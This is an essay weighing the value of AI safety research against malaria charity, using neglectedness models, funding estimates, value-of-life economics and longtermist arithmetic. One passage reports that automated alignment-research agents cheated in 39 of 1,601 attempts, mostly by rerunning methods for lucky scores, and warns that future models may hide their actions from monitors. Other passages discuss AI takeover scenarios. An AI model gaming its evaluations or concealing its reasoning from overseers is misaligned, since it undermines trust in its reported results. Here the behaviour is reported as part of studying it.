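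Neglectedness then depends on how much work other people will do before superintelligence arrives. If the field has 3,000 people and has always grown by 21 per cent a year, the total work done since it began will reach about 23,000 person-years in two years and 106,000 in ten. An extra year of work is worth 4.6 times as much if superintelligence arrives in two years rather than ten. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some problems will attract much more effort later than others, but has no general way to account for this.

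### Why expect a logarithm

The argument that returns are logarithmic starts from our uncertainty about how much effort a problem needs. Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have put in a certain amount of effort, with no benefit before that threshold. For fusion power or machine superintelligence, we may not know even roughly where the threshold is. His rule of thumb is that no range from $X$ to $10X$ should seem more than 30 per cent likely to contain it.

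He then spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the lowest plausible difficulty, $x$, and the highest, $y$. The chance of success by the time people have spent $z$ is

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

For example, alignment might take anything from 100 person-years to a million. If the amount needed has a 25 per cent chance of falling in each of the four factors of ten in that range, each doubling of total effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The value of an extra year of work is then inversely proportional to the work already done. If researchers have spent 10,000 person-years without succeeding, they can rule out the lower two factors of ten, which doubles the estimated chance that the next year of work will solve the problem.

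The model is a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem, or "essentially an ignorance prior," as a commenter on Kwa's essay puts it. The commenter gives the example of a covid vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million could never have paid to distribute doses to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Safety researchers know less about their problem than vaccine makers did, but they know something, and they should rely on the model less as they learn more.

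A similar result holds for a field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulties span several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not generally more valuable. Solving the problems in each order of magnitude then yields roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much effort as the one before. This logarithmic pattern is only approximate. In one of his examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the return to extra effort would halve when total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

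Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, also looks for the pattern in real research. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States have also come at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing resources, although this may not be entirely because researchers made the easy discoveries first.

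Other evidence suggests that the value of an additional researcher falls more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, $N$, the value of one more person falls with $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is much slower than the $1/N$ decline under a logarithm.

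| People in the field | Value of one more, logarithm | Value of one more, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 1/200 | 1/14 |
| 3,000 | 1/500 | 1/22 |

As Cotton-Barratt notes, it isn't clear how well a count of first-rate contributors measures progress. But safety research is young, so the square root is worth taking seriously, and it could change the mathematician's decision. Suppose again that joining a field of six does 200 times as much good as the malaria job. At 600 people, joining would still do 20 times as much good if progress grows with the square root of the field's size, but only twice as much if it grows with the logarithm.

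Safety researchers can't yet use their own results to estimate how the benefit of additional research changes as their field grows. In medicine, researchers can compare the growth of research with the growth of healthy life expectancy. Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which every 3 per cent increase in total research adds 0.6 months of healthy life. Safety researchers have no such measure because the catastrophe they are trying to prevent has never happened.

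### Fields that are too small

A field can also be so small that each newcomer makes the next one more productive. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius, who writes on animal welfare, says he used to count it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on baitfish, or on the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. He came to see it as a disadvantage too, because whoever starts on such a problem has to learn the basics without any earlier work to draw on. He suggests considering the impact that people could have once someone has done this groundwork. Another commenter on Kwa's essay looked into adapting to extreme heat and couldn't recommend it to donors, because he found no organisation working on it that could take their money.

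Feng argues that returns often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If safety research followed such a curve, the hundredth researcher may have contributed more than the seventh, who had hardly anyone to learn from and few shared tools. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise at a very small scale, but isn't sure, because early work on an untouched problem has the added value of showing whether the problem is worth pursuing. It thinks rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems.

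With a few thousand people, the safety field has probably passed the early stage when each new researcher adds more than the last, but some of its branches may not have. An agent-foundations group with half a dozen members could gain a lot from a seventh who can check proofs. The philosopher William MacAskill and two colleagues have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work changes the value of additional work. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, their version also covers problems with constant or rising returns. Leverage is a better measure for a very small group, but estimating it is harder than counting staff.

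### Fields that are small for a reason

The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom Kwa quotes, said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there. Solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but the scientists had no way to attack them. One more physicist would have achieved nothing, even though all three problems were extremely neglected.

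Parts of alignment may be like this. A commenter on Kwa's essay reports Rob Bensinger as saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees no promising way to approach the core problem. If this is right, new researchers will tend to work on easier, related problems, and the core problem will stay neglected however many people join the field.

Whether neglect is a good sign depends partly on what other people care about. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you value an outcome $K$ times as much as society does, you should expect work on it to be $K$ times as effective as other investments, all else being equal. A longtermist can use this argument, since most people give little weight to distant generations. It is weaker for someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today. Legislators and AI executives also want to survive, so if they spend little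 on preventing a catastrophe, they may think it unlikely or doubt that the money would help.

People can also count neglect twice. A grant-maker does this if she rates a field of ten people as very tractable because an eleventh could do a great deal, and then adds a bonus because the field has only ten people. *Review of ITN Critiques* (DirectedEvolution, 2019) includes this criticism. The three-part formula avoids double counting by defining tractability as what a proportional increase would achieve, but many people who use the three words in conversation don't follow that definition.

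The definition breaks down for a problem nobody works on, because any increase from zero is infinite in proportion. The result also depends on whose work we count. An AI company that makes its assistant more truthful in order to sell it helps solve part of the alignment problem, but doesn't appear in any count of safety researchers. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and lowers the tractability score if others are making progress on it by accident.

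### If partial solutions are worth nothing

*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection for problems where nearly all the value comes at the end. One of its examples is getting a friendly AI exactly right, at least if any deviation would still produce a paperclip maximiser. If finishing takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of it is equally necessary, however many came before.

This is a good objection if people know how much work a problem takes. Suppose alignment takes exactly 50,000 person-years. Another hundred would solve it if the field would otherwise reach 49,900 by the deadline, but would achieve nothing if the field would otherwise reach only 10,000. In that case, a crowded field could be a much better choice than an empty one.

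Cotton-Barratt's model gives partial work no value, but the expected returns are still logarithmic because people don't know how much work alignment takes, and it could be almost any amount. 80,000 Hours also treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10 per cent reduction in it. Some partial progress is useful too. A test showing that a system is dangerous could persuade a company not to launch it, even if nobody knows how to make it safe.

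### Research that also makes AI more capable

The formula leaves out any harm the researcher does. Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell, and so may bring superintelligence sooner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

Progress in safety is often hard to tell from general progress. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. They found that many of the safety scores rose along with general ability, so a company could present ordinary improvement as safety work. Others did not, and some got worse as models became more capable. If a score rises with general ability, a safety researcher who works on improving it probably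 adds little, because the company's other engineers would have improved it anyway.

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests when the harm is serious. Suppose 100,000 people work on making AI more capable and 3,000 on making it safe. If a safety researcher accidentally spent a year on average capability work, she would bring superintelligence closer by a hundred-thousandth of a year, or about five minutes. Across the safety field, that adds up to a loss of about 11 days of one person's work, which she could easily make up. But if she made a breakthrough that brought superintelligence a month closer, the field would lose 250 person-years, more than she could replace in several careers.

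People who defend such research answer that the world needs AI that is both safe and useful, because customers who find a safe system too limited will buy a less safe one. This answer is convincing for small improvements to products that companies would sell anyway, but less convincing for a discovery that makes the product possible. A researcher who thinks she has made such a discovery could show it to a few colleagues before publishing it, and she would lose little if she turned out to be wrong.

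### What the field is short of in 2026

The three-part formula treats resources as one quantity, but a safety researcher also needs money, a supervisor, computing power and models to study. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested combining funding $F$ and talent $T$ like this:

$$\text{effective resources} = F^{1/2} \times T^{1/2}$$

If progress is the logarithm of effective resources, one more person adds $k/2T$ and one more dollar adds $k/2F$, where $T$ is the number of people and $F$ is the funding in dollars, so a person is worth as much as $F/T$ dollars. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025, when the field may have had about 2,500 people, so a person was worth about $140,000 a year. With $1 billion and 3,000 people in 2026, the figure is about $333,000. These estimates are crude because they cover only one funder and count commitments as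 spending, but they fit Coefficient Giving's complaint that it has too few people for the projects it wants to support.

The extra money has made people scarcer relative to money, but under the same equations it hasn't raised the value of one more person, which is still $k/2T$. Funding makes that person more productive, but it also moves the field further along the curve of diminishing returns, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The new money would make recruits more valuable only if returns diminished more slowly or if money and people were harder to substitute for each other.

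Researchers' time also seems to be scarce within projects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) write in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that human researcher time is still the bottleneck in correcting models' bad behaviour, because people must propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the method works elsewhere without damaging the model. Computing power did not severely limit their main experiments, each of which took about 30 minutes of training on one advanced chip. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and studying those could require many long and expensive runs.

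Access to models is very uneven. Anyone with a suitable chip can repeat much of the study, because Chen and colleagues published their code and mostly used small, openly available models. But they also tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which outsiders could not have done without the company's permission. Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, as was Zhang, lead author on *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a related study on automatically correcting safety failures. Such a programme can give newcomers supervision, computing power and access to models, so places may be scarcer than salaries. It also gives the company considerable influence over what newcomers study.

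### Researchers that cost $4 an hour

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to train a small model, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, ran the training, and posted the score where the others could read it.

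The rules made it hard to get a good score dishonestly. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability. The agents had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

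For all ten failures, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods the researchers then tried on models up to 4.7 times as large also worked. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chip, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

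The comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see the score and try again, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over all their proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

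They then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. But both groups had read the human-written literature, so this doesn't mean the agents could do without human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, and without the shared results it fell from 23 to 17. Each test was a single run, but the results slightly support the idea that a field becomes more productive when its members have something to build on.

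A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing, but Anthropic warns that future models may not describe their actions as openly.

The test on Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest to what a company would want. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The 65 per cent probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it had been optimising for that audit. Anthropic also sells these models, which is a reason to wait for others to repeat the experiment.

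All ten failures already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They cite a 2026 paper in which Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others argue that automating such research could be dangerous, since people might not notice the automated researchers' mistakes. Research on detecting a superintelligent system that hides its intentions is probably hard to check. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

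One more human researcher probably adds much less to the kind of work that AI agents have automated than she would have before. If agents do as much of this work as 30,000 people would, a field of 3,000 people is in effect a field of 33,000, and with logarithmic returns a newcomer adds an eleventh of what she would have added without the agents. Counting only human researchers would therefore make the work look far more neglected than it is.

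The effect could be the opposite for people who work on what the agents need. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so each failure needs several good benchmarks from different sources. Someone who finds a new kind of failure and a way to measure it could start hundreds of automated experiments. The mathematician would therefore probably do more good by designing tests than by finding another way to reduce sycophancy. This advantage might not last, since Chen and colleagues propose that future systems should generate tests automatically from a few examples of a new failure.

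## How much the risk is worth spending on

A foundation with a billion dollars might have to choose between safety research and malaria medicine. To compare them, it needs to estimate how many deaths the money would prevent in each field, which it can't learn by counting the people who work there. For malaria, it can base the estimate partly on medical trials. For safety research, it has to assume how far the money would lower the chance of a catastrophe, then multiply by the number of people who would die.

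### The cost of saving a life

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If $1 billion of safety research lowers the chance of everyone's death by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each. The money will almost certainly save nobody, because that average comes entirely from the one in 10,000 chance that it saves everyone.

| Assumed fall in the risk from $1 billion (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
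|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 820,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.003 | 250,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.00001 | 820 | $1.2 million |

GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that its 2022–2024 funding for seasonal malaria medicine saved a life for every $4,000 on average. By that standard, the billion dollars should go to safety research if it would lower the risk by more than about 0.003 percentage points.

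Two details could shift this threshold a little. Malaria mostly kills young children, who lose more years of life than the average person would in a catastrophe. On the other hand, if GiveWell had to spend another billion dollars on malaria, some of the money would probably go to less cost-effective work. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to all its programmes in the year to January 2026 and expects to give roughly $1 billion in 2026.

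An older example from GiveWell (2021) shows how it arrives at such a price. In Guinea, $4,500 bought about 1,000 bed nets. People used about 795 of them, which protected 1,431 people. Without the nets, about 12 of these people would have died each year from any cause. Studies suggested that nets would lower this to about 11.4, and the nets last about two years, so they would prevent 1.3 deaths. GiveWell lowered this estimate to one death because its grant would lead other funders to spend some of their money elsewhere.

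GiveWell can check much of this, because surveyors go from house to house to see whether people still have their nets and use them. But nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk, so all the reductions in the table are assumptions. Changing the assumed reduction from 0.01 points to 0.001 is enough to change someone's choice from safety research to malaria.

### What governments pay to prevent a death

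Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use a figure of about $10 million to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. That figure is 2,500 times what GiveWell says it costs to save a life, so a programme could easily be good value for the American government and poor value for a donor willing to help people anywhere.

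In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the government's figure of $10 million a life to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. That is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year if it is spread over the ten or twenty years in which the catastrophe might happen.

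Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the virus. He doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison is only suggestive, because people who stayed at home in 2020 had good reason to think that doing so lowered their own risk, while taxpayers who fund alignment research have to trust that it works.

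His model makes the effect of spending explicit. If $x$ is the share of income that people spend on safety each year, the risk of extinction is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if they spend nothing, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\alpha$ is how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent and would strike once, after ten years. Money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. People count only their own lives. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

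| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

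$$\xi \times T \times W < 1,$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, $T$ is the number of years before the danger, and $W$ is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were five times less effective, or the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, the product would be less than 1 and the best amount would be zero.

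Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly how much should be spent, but that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling suggested at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Philanthropists expect to commit well over a billion dollars in 2026, so spending 1 per cent of GDP would be at least a hundredfold increase.

Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with his own valuation. He estimates that people would pay 60 per cent of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, but spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If we count the cost of all ten years, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount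 to spend in the baseline is zero.

With this correction, a large budget is justified only if the risk is above 1 per cent or more people's lives are counted. For example, if the initial risk is 5 per cent and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. In the baseline, each billion dollars of American spending lowers the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, which comes to roughly $26 million per American life saved, or $1.1 million per life saved worldwide. The worldwide figure is well below what American agencies will pay to save an American life, but it is more than 250 times GiveWell's cost per life saved.

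### Paying for certain safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would give up to make advanced AI safe. They consider a world in which AI has already taken over the important decisions and made the economy grow very fast. In one case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately. If that doesn't happen, there is a 1 per cent chance that its goals go wrong later and everyone dies after 50 years. They find that the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid both risks.

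The result is easier to follow with only the immediate risk, which we can call $p$. The share of consumption that the planner would give up is then

$$1 - e^{-p\,(\ln C_0 + g/\rho)},$$

where $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, $g$ is the growth rate and $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that $\ln C_0$ is about 10.8. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth 19 per cent of consumption. Adding the later risk raises this to 25 per cent.

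A value of 10.8 means that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which seems far too high. If the true multiple were 100, the lowest figure for the two risks would fall from 12 per cent to about 6 per cent. That is still a large share of the world's consumption, so the change doesn't overturn the conclusion.

More importantly, both risks are conditional on an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner say that even Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger would justify giving up 10 per cent. But when they illustrate a view like his, they give a takeover only a 0.5 per cent chance of ever happening. A planner who held that view would give up far less before a takeover than after one.

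The 19 per cent figure also depends on the spending being certain to remove the risk, which no real programme can guarantee. Someone who would pay $50,000 for a certain cure shouldn't pay that much for a drug with a 1 per cent chance of working. A research programme that removed none of the risk would be worth nothing, however terrible the catastrophe. If it removed a tenth of the immediate 1 per cent risk, the planner would give up about 2 per cent of consumption for it, not 19.

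Willingness to pay is also a maximum price, and a sensible planner would spend less if a cheap method worked. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research. They may be right, but showing it requires evidence of what the next dollar of research achieves, and their model doesn't include research.

The planner could also refuse to build the AI, and whether it should depends mostly on how much people gain from becoming very rich. With moderate risk aversion, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30 per cent growth. If welfare keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the limit is 45 per cent. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom reached 97 per cent by counting years of life, so economic models are not yet much use for judging how large a risk would be reasonable.

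### Paying with computing power

A laboratory can do more safety research without a grant by moving computing power to it from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a laboratory that would reach very advanced AI in 18 months if it used half its computing for making models more capable, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. A regulator then lets the laboratory move computing from customers to safety research. This raises safety's share to nearly 15 per cent, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received in that time.

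In the model, if the laboratory does more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Early work helps more because its results protect people in the months that follow.

Taking computing power from capability research would give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free once the laboratory has finished. If customers could use most of that freed computing power, they would lose less by giving up some services now; otherwise, they would lose less from slower capability research.

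The fall from 75 to 51 per cent follows from inputs Gan chose, so it isn't an estimate of what safety research can do. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent. The model is more useful for deciding who should pay for the research than whether it is worth paying for.

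### Adding future generations

Jones gets his large budgets without counting anyone who isn't alive yet. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk counts them all. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for 100 years. The number of future lives is then

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years}} = 10^{16}.$$

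Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of $10^{-8}$) saves $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$ of these lives in expectation. That is 100 million, a hundred times more than saving a million people for certain. Bostrom considers this figure conservative because it leaves out people who might live in space and minds that might run on computers.

If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, saving a life costs $12,000 when only people alive today count. When all $10^{16}$ future people count too, it costs one cent, a price no malaria charity could match.

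Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a general version of this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. For AI, one of their examples, they assume a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and suppose that spending $1 billion would cut that chance by a hundredth, the same 0.001 percentage points. Even with only $10^{14}$ future people, a hundredth of Bostrom's number, each dollar would save one life.

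Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that governments don't need this argument. As Jones notes, they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies large spending on preventing catastrophes, even with no weight on future generations. They also think that a democratic government shouldn't impose a longtermist budget on citizens who don't accept longtermism, but that it could reasonably spend somewhat more than cost-benefit analysis recommends, because many citizens care about their descendants and would pay something to protect them. This approach suits a finance ministry, but a private donor could still choose to spend much more.

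Some people reject Bostrom's sum because they don't think anyone loses out if a future person never exists. On their view, extinction is terrible for the 8.2 billion people who would die, and the $10^{16}$ possible people don't add to the loss. A longtermist can reply that some catastrophes would leave many future people alive but badly off, and those people would have grounds for complaint. That reply applies to a permanent dictatorship run by machines, but not to extinction.

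### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter, and objects to the arithmetic. Bostrom's sum assumes that people who survive the present danger go on to have a very long future. But they will also have to survive the next century, and the one after that. Suppose the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century and each century that people survive is worth $v$. The expected value of the future is

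$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-r)^i\, v = \frac{1-r}{r}\,v.$$

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and later risks stay the same, $V$ rises by exactly $fv$. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whatever the value of $r$. That is a great deal, but far less than ten million centuries.

Bostrom's figures of a billion people living for 100 years give a billion lives per century. If the risk is 10 per cent per century, this formula implies that lowering this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves about 100 future lives in expectation, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. This is awkward for anyone who thinks both that extinction is very likely and that preventing it is astronomically valuable, because a higher risk in every century means a shorter expected future to protect.

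In a later paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad describes three errors that make such calculations too optimistic. People treat a fall in the risk for one century as a fall in the risk for all time. They overlook other dangers that could end the same future, so someone who prevents an AI catastrophe gets credit for a billion years that an engineered pandemic might have cut short. They also assume that the population will be as large as the Earth can support, although birth rates in many countries are already too low to sustain the population.

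The usual reply is that the present danger is exceptional. If humanity survives a few risky centuries, it may become much safer, perhaps because a well-designed superintelligence helps with the other risks, as Jaan Tallinn expects. But Bostrom's sum would hold only if the risk fell extremely far. To last ten million centuries on average, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about one in ten million per century and keep it there.

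A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that this will happen. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a safe future as long as Bostrom describes, the reduction in risk he considers still saves a million lives in expectation. This is a good reply to Thorstad's formula, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on one scenario that its supporters think unlikely.

### Very small probabilities

Bostrom himself described what can go wrong with this kind of reasoning. In his 2009 story *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. Pascal does the calculation and hands over the wallet, which most people think is a mistake.

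One could avoid the mistake by ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, but this causes problems too. Suppose someone offers you a year of happy life, which you can exchange for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, because the prize becomes ten times larger and the chance falls by only a thousandth. After 10,000 exchanges you have about one chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly get nothing. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every option is uncomfortable. You can accept the final gamble, refuse an exchange that looks plainly good, or say that each step is an improvement but the last position isn't better than the first.

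Defenders of safety research often reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny, since many researchers put it at 5 or 10 per cent. They are right about that, but the chance that a donor's money prevents the catastrophe is tiny. In the example where a billion dollars lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, that chance is one in 100,000. One researcher's chance might be smaller still.

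Acting on a chance this small need not be a case of Pascal's mugging. People wear seat belts even though a single journey is very unlikely to end in a crash. But researchers have counted crashes, and they have no comparable count behind the figure of 0.001 points for safety research. That figure could be ten times too high, and it could even have the wrong sign if the research mainly helps companies build more powerful systems. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.001 points and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.00002 points, and the cost per existing life saved rises from $12,000 to about $610,000.

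Longtermists can point out that even a reduction of 0.00002 points is worth a great deal when multiplied by $10^{16}$. But nobody can tell a 51 per cent chance of helping from a 49 per cent chance, so nobody can tell whether the resulting large number should be positive or negative. Such small errors matter less to someone who counts only existing people, because a project then has to lower the risk fairly substantially to compete with malaria medicine at all.

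### Claims of people alive now

A country will spend millions to rescue one trapped miner even when spending the same money on safer roads would save more lives. Many people think this is right, because the miner is a particular person who needs help now. A child with malaria seems to have the same kind of claim to help, but a catastrophe that may never happen gives nobody such a claim.

But a donor who buys bed nets doesn't rescue a particular child either. In GiveWell's example, the nets protect 1,431 people and prevent about 1.3 deaths, and nobody will know who would have died. If only identifiable victims had a special claim, hospital patients would have one, but malaria prevention would be in much the same position as safety research.

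A better version of the objection compares what each person gains. The nets in Guinea lower the average person's risk of death by about one in 1,100 over two years. If a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by 0.001 percentage points, each person alive gains only a one in 100,000 chance of being saved. Someone who thinks we should help whoever has the strongest individual claim will choose the nets, however many people the research would protect.

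Under this view, though, a government should protect one person from a one-in-1,000 risk before protecting a million people from a one-in-100,000 risk, even though the second choice would prevent ten deaths on average. Most people would want the number of people at risk to matter too. A donor could reasonably give extra weight to those who face the greatest danger now, perhaps by treating a life saved from malaria as worth two or three lives saved in a catastrophe. That would double or triple the risk reduction that safety research has to achieve, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about how much it does achieve.

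### Whose probability to use

The budget also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about this more than about almost anything else in the calculation. Growiec and Prettner divide the question into four parts. Let $p_1$ be the chance that AI comes to outperform people at all economically valuable work, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over, $p_3$ the chance that it has the wrong goals from the start, and $p_4$ the chance that its goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The probability of catastrophe is

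$$p_1 p_2 p_3 + p_1 p_2 (1-p_3)\,p_4.$$

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the answer is about 19 per cent. If the first is 50 per cent and the other three are 1 per cent each, it is about 0.01 per cent. People's answers can therefore differ more than a thousandfold even if they roughly agree on how capable AI will become.

Growiec and Prettner also list the overall estimates of well-known people, most of them from a website that campaigns for a pause in AI development. LeCun's is under 0.01 per cent, Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton's about 50 per cent, and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, above 95 per cent. In March 2026, Metaculus users gave a 5 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. They may be too optimistic, because forecasters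 can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

The table below shows what these estimates imply if a catastrophe kills everyone alive today. The two columns differ in how much of the risk a billion dollars is assumed to remove.

| Estimate of the risk | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of it | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 0.01% | $120,000 | $12 million |
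| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $3,200 | $320,000 |
| Metaculus, 3% | $410 | $41,000 |
| Median AI researcher, 10% | $120 | $12,000 |
| Hinton, 50% | $24 | $2,400 |

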